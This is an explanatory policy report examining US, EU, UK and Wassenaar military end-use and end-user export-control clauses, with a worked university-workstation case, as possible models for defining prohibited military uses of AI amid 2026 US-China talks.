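# Military end-use and end-user clauses in export controls as models for defining prohibited uses of AI

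## What are military end-use and end-user clauses, and why look to them for AI?

A military end-use or end-user clause is an export control rule that requires a seller to get government permission to export a product that would otherwise need none, when the product is going to a military purpose (the end use) or to a body that counts as military (the end user). The United States, the European Union and China all have such rules. They wrote them mainly for physical goods and technical know-how, but anyone drafting a rule on AI faces the same underlying difficulty.

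Some products serve many purposes. The same machine tool can cut parts for airliners and fighter jets, a computer chip can go into a hospital scanner or a missile, and a general AI model can help with a school timetable or a list of targets. Banning such products outright would stop a great deal of harmless activity to prevent a little that is dangerous. Banning only "military use" also fails, because the term has no clear limit when armies also buy payroll software, weather forecasts and bread. A workable clause has to specify which uses count as military, in words that a sales office can apply before the goods leave.

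### Item, use and user

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad, often with conditions on how the recipient may use it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson, 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department licensing official, describes how officials from several departments review each application. They consider, among other things, whether the item suits the stated use and how likely the buyer is to divert it to another use or user. An item that requires a licence can therefore still be exported if officials approve the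 application, but a policy of refusing every application turns the requirement into a ban.

A rule can attach the requirement to an item, its use or its user. A list-based control attaches it to the item. The US Commerce Control List, for example, describes products by their technical features, so an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether a product is on it. A catch-all control attaches the requirement to the use or user, so it can cover products that appear on no list. Nilsson described the basic principle of catch-all controls as restricting the end use or end user "instead of" the equipment's capabilities.

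Nilsson illustrates the difference with a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. Under a list-based control, the seller compares the computer's performance with the threshold on the list, and if it falls below the threshold, the sale goes ahead whoever the customer is. Under a catch-all control, the order is a red flag even if the computer falls below the threshold, because a bakery has no obvious need for such a machine. A red flag is a warning sign that obliges the seller to inquire further. If the inquiry points to a forbidden use, the seller must apply for a licence even though the computer is not listed.

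Catch-all controls could apply to a huge range of exports. According to Nilsson, over 95 percent of US exports were subject to the EAR but not on the control list. To keep this manageable, the rules make the duty to get a licence depend on what the exporter knows. *Control Policy* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is the part of the EAR that collects its use-based and user-based rules. Its nuclear provision requires a licence if the exporter knows that an item will be used, directly or indirectly, in any of the nuclear activities it describes. BIS can also notify a company that a given sale needs a licence, but the exporter's duty applies even without such notice.

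Industry would have preferred lists to catch-all clauses. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for the US Congress, describes a proposal by the National Association of Manufacturers for a single published list of every product, country and end user that required a licence, with no catch-all. Exporters would then have known exactly which sales needed a licence. The study warns that a front company named on a list can move, rename itself or dissolve and start again. It adds that publication can reveal how a government got its information, and that the information may be wrong. It also describes a supplier who receives an order from a military research establishment for parts suited to calutrons, the machines that Iraq built to enrich uranium. If the parts are on no list, the supplier may guess their purpose but feel no obligation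 to tell anyone.

### How catch-all controls arose and spread

Catch-all controls date from about a decade before Iraq's weapons purchases made them prominent. According to Nilsson, US officials realised in the 1970s that common goods needing no licence could help other countries build weapons of mass destruction, and in the early 1980s they introduced a catch-all for nuclear uses. There was no equivalent for missiles or for chemical and biological weapons, and before and during the Gulf War of 1991 the US government discovered that Iraq had been using fairly ordinary dual-use items to make these.

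In *Testimony* to a House subcommittee, Gary Milhollin (1990) described a shipment of furnaces to Iraq that the US government stopped only at the last minute. Iraq had declared that the furnaces were for making artificial limbs, but they could also be used to make bomb and missile parts. The government had already removed this type of furnace from its control list.

The furnace case shows a gap in the list, which a catch-all can fill. But much of what Iraq bought already required a licence. According to *Licensing Mass Destruction*, an analysis by the Wisconsin Project, the research group that Milhollin directed, the Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq between 1985 and 1990, most of them dual-use. Officials approved these exports after seeing applications that gave the buyer's name and the claimed civilian purpose, so a wider licence requirement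 would have changed nothing. They misjudged whether the declared use was true, and every use-based rule depends on that judgement.

The US government responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. President George H. W. Bush (1991), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, reported to Congress that the government had announced the initiative on 13 December 1990 and published the implementing rules on 13 March 1991. A licence requirement already existed for nuclear uses, and the initiative introduced a similar one for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. A few days before the rules were published, the White House (1991) said that they would apply to exporters who "know or are informed" that they are assisting such a programme, and promised that legitimate commerce would not suffer unfairly.

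In the December announcement, the government also approved high-performance computers for Brazil, India and China, with safeguards meant to keep them in peaceful civilian use. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* objected that the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company with a history of helping Iraq develop long-range missiles. So the government extended its use-based controls on the same day that it relied on promises about use from a customer whose record gave reason to doubt them.

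Use-based rules also served an economic purpose, because they let a government release an item to the general market while keeping some control over the few sales that worry it. With the Cold War over, the United States was dropping many items from its control lists. Nilsson said the number of individual licences processed had fallen from 175,000 in 1980 to fewer than 13,000 in the year before the speech, and presented the initiative as the way to balance freer trade against the risk of proliferation.

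They remained largely national rules, however. Stewart, in a study of international nuclear trade controls, argues that the Iraq episode improved those controls, but too narrowly, because governments preferred ad hoc and voluntary measures to universal, treaty-based ones. Governments were prioritizing the indefinite extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Anyone who hopes to put use-based language into an agreement between states would therefore be drawing mostly on the experience of governments instructing their own companies.

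Extending the method from weapons of mass destruction to conventional arms was harder to justify as a common standard. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and restrict nuclear ones, so a rule against helping to make them can be defended as such a standard, but no treaty requires states to give up their armies. A clause against military use therefore has to specify whose military it covers, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected less agreement on that question after the Cold War blocs had gone. According to its study, Germany already had a catch-all control on all its dual-use technology exports, but in negotiations with its European partners it seemed willing to settle for a common rule limited to weapons of mass destruction and missiles.

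The United States expanded its controls country by country. In 2007 BIS began to require licences for a set of otherwise unrestricted items when the exporter knew that they were for a military end use in China. By March 2024, according to the Control Policy text, the main military clause covered listed items bound for military uses or users in Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela, and every item subject to the EAR bound for military uses or users in Russia or Belarus. A separate and stricter rule on military intelligence dates from January 2021. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending the military clause to all items subject to the EAR and to all the countries to which the United States generally refuses to export arms, plus Macau. In the thirty-odd years since the Iraqi furnaces, the catch-all had grown from a safeguard against a few kinds of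 weapon into a broad means of restricting supplies to rival armed forces.

### Why the precedent is attractive for AI

List-based control works because the seller still has the item while the government decides whether to allow the export. Some AI models are released without this chance to intervene. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) defines an open-weight release as one whose trained parameters are available to download or run locally. These parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run the model. Once a developer has published them, copies sit on machines in many countries and no authority can recall them, so governments permanently lose control over the item. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) therefore advises states that depend on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, as insurance against losing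 access to closed models.

The US and China have both encouraged open-weight releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of the same year calls for open-source communities across borders. The Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are among the results. Neither country has had much binding law aimed at what is distinctive about these releases. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that the US had no enforceable framework specific to open-weight models, and that Chinese rules mostly concerned content, intellectual property and users' rights. In the summer of 2026, the US government considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models and met organised opposition. Even a strict rule would leave the weights available to everyone outside its reach.

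Chips and closed models are different because their owners can still withhold them, and the two governments openly disagree about them. An agreement on who may have which capabilities would require one government to accept a permanent disadvantage. Under a promise about use, each side would keep its models and give up only particular uses of them, which it may be glad to do if it fears the same conduct from the other.

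Diplomacy in 2026 gives this argument some support. The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September they held a first dialogue, which Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, set against President Trump's public rejection of such guardrails. They also agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* channel (2026), and on a standing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the subject of Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

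The nearest thing to a commitment on how AI is used came from Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The same story reports that the Commerce Department had moved that week to tighten China's access to advanced chips and to rented computing power abroad. The governments could apparently agree on one use of AI while still contesting access to the technology. It is unclear how much they agreed on. *Trump and Xi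 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week later neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

There are two serious reasons to doubt this approach. First, an export clause binds a seller, who is usually separate from the buyer and whose own government can punish violations. When a state promises not to use its own model in a certain way, there is no seller to bind, so export law is more useful for defining the forbidden use than for policing it. Second, a promise about use may come too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes caps on the size of training runs, with inspectors to check that developers use only approved techniques, on the premise that more general and capable models are more hazardous in themselves. If that is right, a model may do harm that no user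 intended. The case for use-based commitments is strongest for harms that someone chooses to cause.

### Three tests for a clause

To judge a clause on use, it helps to ask whether people can tell in advance what it covers, whether someone can detect a breach, and whether it leaves civilian use alone.

Early experience with the US catch-all shows why the first matters. Exporters told the government they did not know which users and uses concerned it, and officials began informing them case by case largely in response. The Shenzhen pledge has a similar weakness. Bessent spoke in one sentence of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in another of no "major military operation" without a human. The first phrase might cover a maintenance schedule, and the second might leave out a single drone strike.

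Detection is harder to judge from the record. The Office of Technology Assessment found no firm that had been penalised for failing to seek a licence for something it allegedly knew would serve a banned project. Firms may have complied, officials may seldom have noticed violations, or knowledge may have been too hard to prove. An inspector can at least visit a factory to see what a furnace is being used to make, but there is much less to inspect when a model has been copied. Whether a human was truly involved in a decision may depend on how long someone looked at a screen before approving it.

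The catch-all's defenders could argue that it limited the burden on civilian use by requiring a direct link between the product and the weapons programme, as BIS's predecessor spelled out in guidance of December 1993. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that makers of toilet paper and light bulbs had nothing to fear, though other companies might have to make "intelligent guesses" about their customers. Nilsson, who favoured the controls, conceded that they had at times burdened both government and industry. The Shenzhen pledge should place little burden on civilian use because it concerns only military decisions. But this also makes a breach harder to detect, since the evidence would lie inside command systems that neither government is likely to open to the other.

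## How does US law define a military end use and a military end user?

The main US clause is section 744.21 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. It defines a military end use by reference to existing government lists of weapons and other military goods, and a military end user partly by reference to military end use. It has no general definition of "military", so its scope depends heavily on the few verbs that connect an ordinary product to a listed weapon. BIS has changed those verbs over the years.

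### Countries, items and "in part"

For China and the four countries grouped with it, the clause applies only to the items in a supplement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User* licence requirement. The supplement is short compared with the full Commerce Control List, but many of the goods on it are ordinary, including computers above a modest speed, general-purpose electronic equipment, some hydraulic fluids, marine boilers and parts for civil aircraft. The clause has no such limit for Russia and Belarus, so even an American desk lamp going to a Russian barracks needs a licence.

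The clause also covers these countries' military end users abroad, but only if BIS has put them on a published list. An exporter can therefore rely on the lists to learn whether a Chinese-owned firm in Germany is a Chinese military end user, but has to determine for itself whether a firm in China meets the definition.

An exporter must get a licence when it knows that the item is "intended, entirely or in part," for a military end use or user. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The words "in part" cover equipment with both civilian and military uses. A machine tool that makes tractor parts for eleven months of the year and tank parts for one is partly for a military end use, and the text sets no minimum share. A clause limited to "mainly" military use would not cover that machine.

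Officials review licence applications for China and the other countries in its group with a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Their policy is to deny applications for Russia and Belarus, except those for basic food and medicine, which they consider case by case. The only licence exception covers certain exports involving US government agencies.

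### What counts as a use

An item can have a military end use in two ways. The first is incorporation into something on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of weapons and related equipment, or into a "600 series" item. The 600 series is the Commerce Department's label for military goods on its own control list, such as certain armoured vehicles. The second is wider and covers any item that "supports or contributes to" developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing those military goods.

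Suppose a US firm sells to a depot that services missiles. A chip that goes into a guidance unit meets the first test, and a test bench that mechanics use to check the unit meets the second. The depot's payroll software also contributes to maintenance in a loose sense, because it helps keep the mechanics at work, and the regulation does not specify how direct the contribution must be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in December 2021, interpret contributing as "direct facilitation" and give installation, inspection and test equipment as examples. On that reading, the payroll software is probably outside the definition of military end use.

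Because the definition borrows from existing lists, the seller does not have to decide what makes an activity military. Officials have already described the relevant goods in technical detail, and when they revise the lists, the clause changes too. But the definition covers only activities centred on a listed item. An army that uses a commercial computer to plan troop movements or choose recruits is not obviously operating, repairing or producing anything on the munitions list. This gap matters little for machine tools and bearings, but more for products that mainly handle information, such as AI models.

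In the same document, an exporter raised a similar problem, asking about a distributor of ordinary laptops and phones who knew that a military customer might use them to command troops. BIS replied that the distributor was not itself a military end user, but that the exporter would need a licence if it knew the distributor meant to pass the goods on for a military end use. BIS did not say whether commanding troops from a standard laptop is a military end use.

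### Who counts as a user

The clause instead covers many such purchases because of who the buyer is. It defines military end users as the armed services, the national guard, the national police, government intelligence or reconnaissance organisations, and any other person or organisation whose work is "intended to support" a military end use. Military intelligence organisations are excluded from this definition because a separate section covers them.

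WilmerHale's *New Commerce Department FAQs Require Due Diligence by Exporters* (2020), a law firm's advice to clients, called this definition particularly challenging for exporters. The word "intended" leaves unclear whose intention counts and how a foreign seller would discover it. In its FAQs, BIS avoids this difficulty by treating an organisation as a military end user if it develops, produces, maintains or uses military items. BIS mentions state-owned enterprises as an example of bodies that may qualify.

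Once a buyer meets that test, the purpose of a sale no longer affects whether the seller needs a licence. A Chinese company that makes airliner parts and a few fighter parts is a military end user, and a US firm needs a licence to sell it anything in the supplement, including equipment for the airliner line. BIS sets no minimum volume of military work for a company to count as a military end user. A company that does only civilian work is outside the definition, even if the state owns it.

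The test is harder to apply to large organisations because it applies to "the specific end user" who receives the item. The exporter has to weigh military work by the recipient's parent company or subsidiary, but that work alone does not make the recipient a military end user. A freight forwarder is not an end user, and a firm that builds computer systems for the general market is not a military end user merely because some of its customers are.

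The inclusion of the police has little to do with war. According to the same answers, national police authority in China, including Hong Kong, can extend from the ministry down to subordinate bureaus, so a local police office may be a "military end user". An AI rule that borrowed the term would also cover police, perhaps unintentionally.

### How the wording widened

The definitions go back to a 2003 rule on computer chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors*. The rule dropped licence requirements for most general-purpose microprocessors to most destinations, after a group of exporting countries agreed to relax their common list. Manufacturers were selling these chips in huge numbers for computers and phones, and performance was rising so fast that officials had to keep adjusting the threshold to avoid spending limited resources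 on mass-market goods. The rule replaced the general requirement with section 744.17, which requires a licence when a chip is going to a military end use or user in countries of national security concern.

Section 744.17 was still in force in August 2026, with a threshold of 5 billion calculations per second, low enough to include an ordinary laptop's processor. It now also covers software and technology for making such chips. The section, published in eCFR as *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, defines "military end use" differently from section 744.21 in the same chapter of US law. Under section 744.17, a chip has a military end use if it goes into a military item, or into a commodity "designed for" the use, development, production or deployment of military items. Standard office equipment that an army uses was not designed for that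 purpose, so a chip inside it seems to fall outside this definition.

The chip rule also has a supplement of examples, which section 744.21 lacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Military End-Use Examples for § 744.17* (2003) lists eight kinds of system. Some are weapons, such as cruise missiles. Others are described by what they do: searching for and tracking targets, command and communications, electronic or information warfare, and intelligence or surveillance "suitable for supporting military operations". A salesperson can understand these descriptions without having read the munitions list. They are also closer than a list of hardware to the work an army might give an AI model, although "suitable for" could cover many civilian cameras and databases.

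*Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), applied a military end-use control to exports to China. BIS published a draft in July 2006 and received 57 comments totalling more than a thousand pages. Exporters complained that "deployment" and "support" were too vague to apply to real sales, and BIS accepted much of this criticism. It modelled the final definition on the chip rule, relied on the terms "use", "development" and "production", which the EAR already defined, and limited "deployment" to a single entry for aircraft and their engines. It also cut the list of affected items from 47 control-list entries to 31 full or partial ones, covering about 20 products, after weighing each item's military value against its availability elsewhere and the size of US civilian sales.

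Among other cuts, BIS removed products with weak encryption from the draft list. Products with stronger encryption could go to China under an existing exception, and commenters pointed out that a manufacturer could therefore escape the new control by adding more cryptography.

The 2007 rule covered only military end uses. Some commenters wanted BIS to publish the names of Chinese military end users, which would have moved the work of identifying them from companies to the government. BIS refused, saying the control depended on how an item would be used, "not necessarily by whom". An aircraft factory with military and civilian lines could therefore buy a listed tool for the civilian line without needing a US licence under this clause.

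In April 2020, BIS extended the clause to cover military end users in China, as it had done for Russia and Venezuela in 2014. BIS cited China's "widespread civil-military integration" as a reason for closer scrutiny of buyers (Federal Register, 2020). If the same organisation does both civilian and military work, a seller abroad is unlikely to be able to track which work a tool is used for, so a rule about the organisation is easier to apply. However, such a rule also restricts sales for genuinely civilian use.

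The 2020 rule also broadened the definition of military end use. The older text relied on the EAR's definition of "use", which joins six activities, from operation to refurbishing, with "and", so a tool that served only to overhaul fighter engines might not have qualified. BIS listed the six activities separately so that any one of them is enough. It also replaced the requirement that an item be "for" these activities with "supports or contributes to". According to BIS's answers to exporters, this also broadened the definition of a military end user, because that definition refers to military end use, even though its own wording did not change.

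BIS added seventeen control-list entries to the supplement, many of them for electronics. They included the weaker encryption products that BIS had removed in 2007. The rule thus restored both the disputed products and the disputed word "support", this time without prior public comment, because the law exempted it from that step. BIS also replaced case-by-case review with the presumption of denial.

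It is hard to tell how much the narrower clause had achieved. BIS reported receiving only two or three applications a year for military end uses in China and for military end uses or users in Russia and Venezuela. It thought exporters did not apply because they expected a refusal. That may be right, but there would also be few applications if exporters seldom recognised a military end use or chose not to look for one.

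### The Military End-User List

Once the clause for China covered military end users, the earlier objection to naming them no longer applied, and in December 2020 BIS created the Military End-User List. *Commerce Creates Military End User List*, a note by the law firm Wiley, counts 103 organisations in the first batch, 58 of them Chinese and 45 Russian. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations to list. An organisation that wants to be removed has to explain why it is not a military end user.

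CustomsMobile's *'Military End-User' (MEU) List* reproduces the list as it stood in August 2026. All the entries were under China, including a few in Hong Kong, because Russian and Belarusian military end users now belong on the separate Entity List. Most were makers of aircraft, engines and parts, but the list also included a toxicology laboratory, a satellite weather bureau, an institute of oceanography and Hong Kong's Government Flying Service. The entries give names, addresses and publication references but no reasons, so an exporter cannot tell from the weather bureau's entry which of its activities made it a military end user, or whether a similar bureau elsewhere would qualify.

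The list gives exporters notice of some military end users, but an unlisted company may also be one. The regulation makes exporters responsible for checking unlisted organisations in the named countries against the definition. An exhaustive list would be far easier to use, but a listed company could get around it by buying through a new one, a weakness the Office of Technology Assessment identified in 1994. In September 2025 BIS tried to close part of that gap by extending the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. That November it suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

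### Military intelligence and the reach of "support"

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) added a stricter clause for military intelligence, section 744.22. Congress had told the president in 2018 to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services. Section 744.21 already covered those services, but for China it applied only to items listed in the supplement. Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the EAR.

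The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* currently applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and to countries that the United States embargoes or classes as supporters of terrorism. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. The section names some, including Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, but the list is not exhaustive within the covered countries. Civilian intelligence agencies remain under section 744.21.

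The definition of military-intelligence end *use* is narrower than the term suggests. It covers only work, such as development or repair, on a munitions-list or 600-series item meant to support a military-intelligence organisation. Sorting intercepted messages on a commercial server does not clearly qualify, but if the server itself goes to the intelligence organisation, the end-user definition still covers the sale.

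The 2021 rule also rewrote section 744.6, which restricts what "US persons" (broadly, American citizens, residents and companies) may do, even when no American product is involved. The section previously covered weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and BIS added military intelligence. A US person now needs a licence to "support" these activities. Support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, arranging such a shipment, and performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the end use or user. Examples include financing, servicing and negotiating.

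The rule on US persons' activities sets a very low bar for "support". Before 2021 it applied only when a US person knew that an activity would "directly assist" one of the forbidden ends, but BIS removed the requirement of directness to match the wording that Congress had used. For goods under section 744.21, BIS still interprets "supports or contributes to" as *direct* facilitation. "Support" therefore covers much more when an American consults for a military-intelligence service than when an American test bench is used in a missile depot. The difference may be justified, because there are fewer intelligence services than arms factories and little innocent trade with those services. But a drafter who copied "support" into a new agreement without a definition would leave open the most important question, which is how direct the support must be.

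### The 2024 proposals

In July 2024 BIS proposed to sort military end users into separate groups, explaining that it had received many questions about organisations that assist armed forces without belonging to them. Under the proposal, "military end user" would have meant the armed services and national guard, plus anyone performing their functions, such as mercenaries and paramilitary forces. Firms that design, make or repair military goods would have become "military-support end users".

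Sales to armed forces would have needed a licence for every item subject to the EAR, while sales to supporting firms would have needed one only for items on the Commerce Control List. An aircraft factory could still have bought unlisted office furniture without a licence, but an air force could not. This would still have tightened controls on Chinese firms, because the control list is much longer than the present supplement. The definition of a supporting firm also dropped the word "intended", so a company's actual support for military end uses would have been enough. A seller would also have needed a licence for any item, listed or not, that it knew was for a military end use.

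BIS's proposal would have made intelligence a separate category, covering civilian and military agencies, and private bodies working for them, in 45 countries. These included Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam as well as US adversaries. A companion rule would have moved the national police from the military definition to a new class of foreign-security end users. BIS also wanted to extend its restrictions on US persons to cover work for foreign armed forces and military production. Its examples included helping an electronics company develop chips that a targeted country's armed services had ordered, and providing information technology services for an intelligence agency's ordinary business. To limit the effect, BIS proposed to exempt purely administrative services and, for the new controls, routine carriage by shipping lines and airlines.

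None of the proposed changes had become law by the summer of 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* summarised a Commerce Department agenda that still listed the military and intelligence measure as a proposed rule, with a target of August 2025. In July 2026 the table of contents of BIS's chapter on use and user controls had no section for military-support or foreign-security end users, and section 744.22 still had its military-intelligence heading. CustomsMobile's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User* shows that the supplement of items for China, which the proposal would have abolished, was in force on 26 August. Exporters therefore still had to apply the older definitions, which put police and arms factories in a single category of user.

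### A workstation for a university laboratory

Suppose an American company receives an order for a workstation from an imaging laboratory at a civilian university in China. The laboratory analyses scans for city hospitals and also has a contract with the armed forces. The workstation is fast enough to fall within the supplement's entry for computers (above 0.5 "weighted teraflops", a measure of calculating speed) but too slow to need a licence for China on performance alone. Section 744.21 therefore covers both the country and the item, and whether the company needs a licence depends on the laboratory's military contract.

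If the contract is for reading soldiers' X-rays, the company probably needs no licence. Diagnosing a broken leg does not help operate, repair or produce an item on the munitions list, so there is no military end use. The laboratory is not part of the armed services, and its work does not make it a developer or user of military items. The answer could change if the laboratory planned to pass the workstation on to a military hospital, which would then be the end user. BIS tells exporters to check how such a hospital is actually related to the armed services and which patients it treats. According to BIS, the supplement does not cover a computer of this class that is built into an unlisted medical device or shipped with it, but it does cover the same computer sent later as a spare part.

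Now suppose the contract is for calibrating the sensors of military drones. If the workstation will do any of that work, it is partly for a military end use and the company needs a licence. If the laboratory will use the workstation only for hospital scans and do all its drone work on an older machine, the use is civilian, but the laboratory is a military end user because it helps to develop or maintain military items. The company still needs a licence, however small the drone contract. Before the 2020 rule took effect, it would not have needed one in this second case, because the clause for China then covered only the use of the item sold.

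The company can apply and try to overcome the presumption of denial by showing that the workstation will have an exclusively civilian use. The laboratory's promise may not be enough. BIS suggests that companies with suppliers in China document what goes to the supplier and what comes back. A laboratory that returns only analysed images to a hospital would have a harder time proving which machine produced them.

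If a different department has the drone contract, the result is less certain. The company has to look at the laboratory itself, but it cannot ignore what it knows about the rest of the university. Shared staff or a shared computer room would presumably matter a lot. The company must always check the Military End-User List, but the list is conclusive only if it names the laboratory.

The rules are hardest to apply if the laboratory has a contract to analyse satellite photographs for the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department. Section 744.22 would apply to any American item, listed or not, that was intended even partly for the bureau. But the workstation stays in the laboratory, and the bureau receives only the results. BIS defines an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, which suggests that the laboratory is the end user. It is also unclear whether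 analysing photographs counts as work on a munitions item. A lawyer could therefore argue that the sale falls outside the definitions of both end use and end user, but a cautious company would ask BIS before shipping.

Section 744.6 depends less on where the machine is. If an American technician knows about the contract and services the workstation, that service may benefit a military-intelligence end user, so it needs a licence even if the workstation is Japanese.

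## How do the European Union, China and other states define military use?

A European company that received the laboratory's order for a workstation would face a narrower rule than its American rival. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) controls unlisted dual-use items based on what the buyer will do with them and whether the buyer's country is under an arms embargo, and it has no category of military end user.

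### The EU's three limbs

Under Article 4, an unlisted item has a military end use if it is for:

- incorporation into goods on a member state's military list;
- use as production, test or analytical equipment, or as a component of such equipment, for developing, producing or maintaining those goods; or
- use as an unfinished product in a plant that makes them.

A gyroscope for a missile, an oscilloscope used to check it at a depot and a rough casting for a gun factory would all qualify. A separate provision covers parts for military goods that were exported from an EU country without permission. As in the American clause, an item qualifies if it is intended "entirely or in part" for such a use, according to the official EUR-Lex summary.

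The EU text differs from the American one mainly in having no general verb like "supports". The American definition can cover any kind of product that directly facilitates the operation of a listed weapon. The EU definition covers three kinds of equipment used for three activities, and operating a weapon is not one of them. For example, a commercial computer that works out firing positions for an artillery battery but is not built into any gun probably falls outside Article 4, while an American exporter would have good reason to apply for a licence. Software counts as an item under EU law, so the definition covers a program that runs inside a missile but not one that plans an army's supply runs.

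The EU's military end-use controls also exclude most services. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) explains that the 2021 regulation extended controls on brokering (arranging sales between other countries) to military end uses in embargoed countries. These brokering controls and the new controls on technical assistance cover only items on the EU's control list, so helping an embargoed army run ordinary office servers needs no licence under these provisions.

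The EU also deals with repression separately from war. According to EUR-Lex, exporters need permission for cyber-surveillance items likely to be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. This rule describes the abuse itself instead of classing the police as military end users, which makes it easier to defend to a government that considers its police civilian.

The workstation is arguably test equipment for military goods if it will calibrate drone sensors. If it will only analyse hospital scans, the laboratory's drone contract is irrelevant, though it would matter under the American clause.

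All this assumes that China counts as an embargoed country. EU Monitor reproduces the regulation's definition of an arms embargo, which refers to formal decisions and common positions of the EU's Council and to embargoes imposed by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China rests on a 1989 declaration by European leaders, which is not obviously any of these, so it is open to argument whether Article 4 covers China.

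Under the embargo requirement, the drafter does not have to decide which countries' militaries are objectionable, because another body has already decided. The requirement would be of little use in an agreement between rivals, since neither would sign a text that treated it as unfit to receive arms.

### The 2003 Wassenaar statement

The closest thing to an international definition comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty exporting states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The United States, Japan, Britain, Russia and most EU members belong to it, but China does not. In 2003 the members agreed a statement on unlisted dual-use items, which the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) still included in a compilation of best-practice documents. SIPRI's *Transfer controls and destruction* covers the members' review of the arrangement's work, also in 2003.

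The statement commits members to requiring a licence for exports of unlisted items to an embargoed destination when the government tells the exporter that the items are or may be for a military end use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence.

The members did not agree on a definition of military end use, so each state adopts its own. A footnote offers, as a guide, use in conjunction with an item on that state's military list. This is looser than the EU's wording. For example, a lorry that tows a howitzer is used in conjunction with it but is not incorporated into it.

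Leaving the term open did little harm among governments that already shared control lists and mostly trusted each other's licensing officers. Adversaries would have more reason to exploit this, because each could define the term to exclude its own conduct.

### Britain adds users

Britain kept the EU's three-part definition of military end-use when it left the EU. It added a rule about users on 19 May 2022, according to *NTE 2022/17* (2022), a government notice to exporters. On the same day it added China, Hong Kong and Macau to its list of embargoed destinations, which avoided the uncertainty in the EU text.

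The Export Control Joint Unit's *Military end-use controls*, last updated in May 2026, explains the UK's current rules for 17 destinations. The user rule applies to a "relevant entity", meaning military and paramilitary forces, police forces, security services and government intelligence organisations. The term also covers anyone who buys, researches, develops, produces or uses items on their behalf. The British definition omits the American qualifier "national" before "police forces", so it covers a town police force without further interpretation.

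The user rule applies much more narrowly than this definition suggests, because the government must first inform the exporter in writing. Officials must also judge that the export could lead to one of a set of harms, such as a threat to British security, internal repression or a breach of human rights. The rule exempts medical goods for civilians, widely available consumer goods, and software and technology generally available to the public. This last exemption would seem to cover an AI model anyone can download.

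One example in *Military end-use controls* closely resembles the workstation case. A company sells analytical equipment to a laboratory at a state-owned university in an embargoed country. The laboratory declares an innocent purpose, but other teams that do military research can use the same equipment. The company needs a licence if the government has told it that one is required, whereas an American exporter would have to work out for itself whether it needed one.

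This spares British companies much guesswork, but it depends on the government learning of the sale in time. According to the guidance, the letters usually follow a licence application or the detention of a shipment at the border. If a company sees no reason to apply and customs officers do not stop the goods, it may never get a letter.

### Japan's test of weapons work

Japan reformed its export controls in response to the war in Ukraine. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's presentation *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025) explains that Japanese machine tools and electronic components had turned up in the production of conventional weapons after Russia's invasion. Until 9 October 2025, an exporter of unlisted goods to most countries needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if the ministry notified it. Since then, exporters have had to apply two tests themselves.

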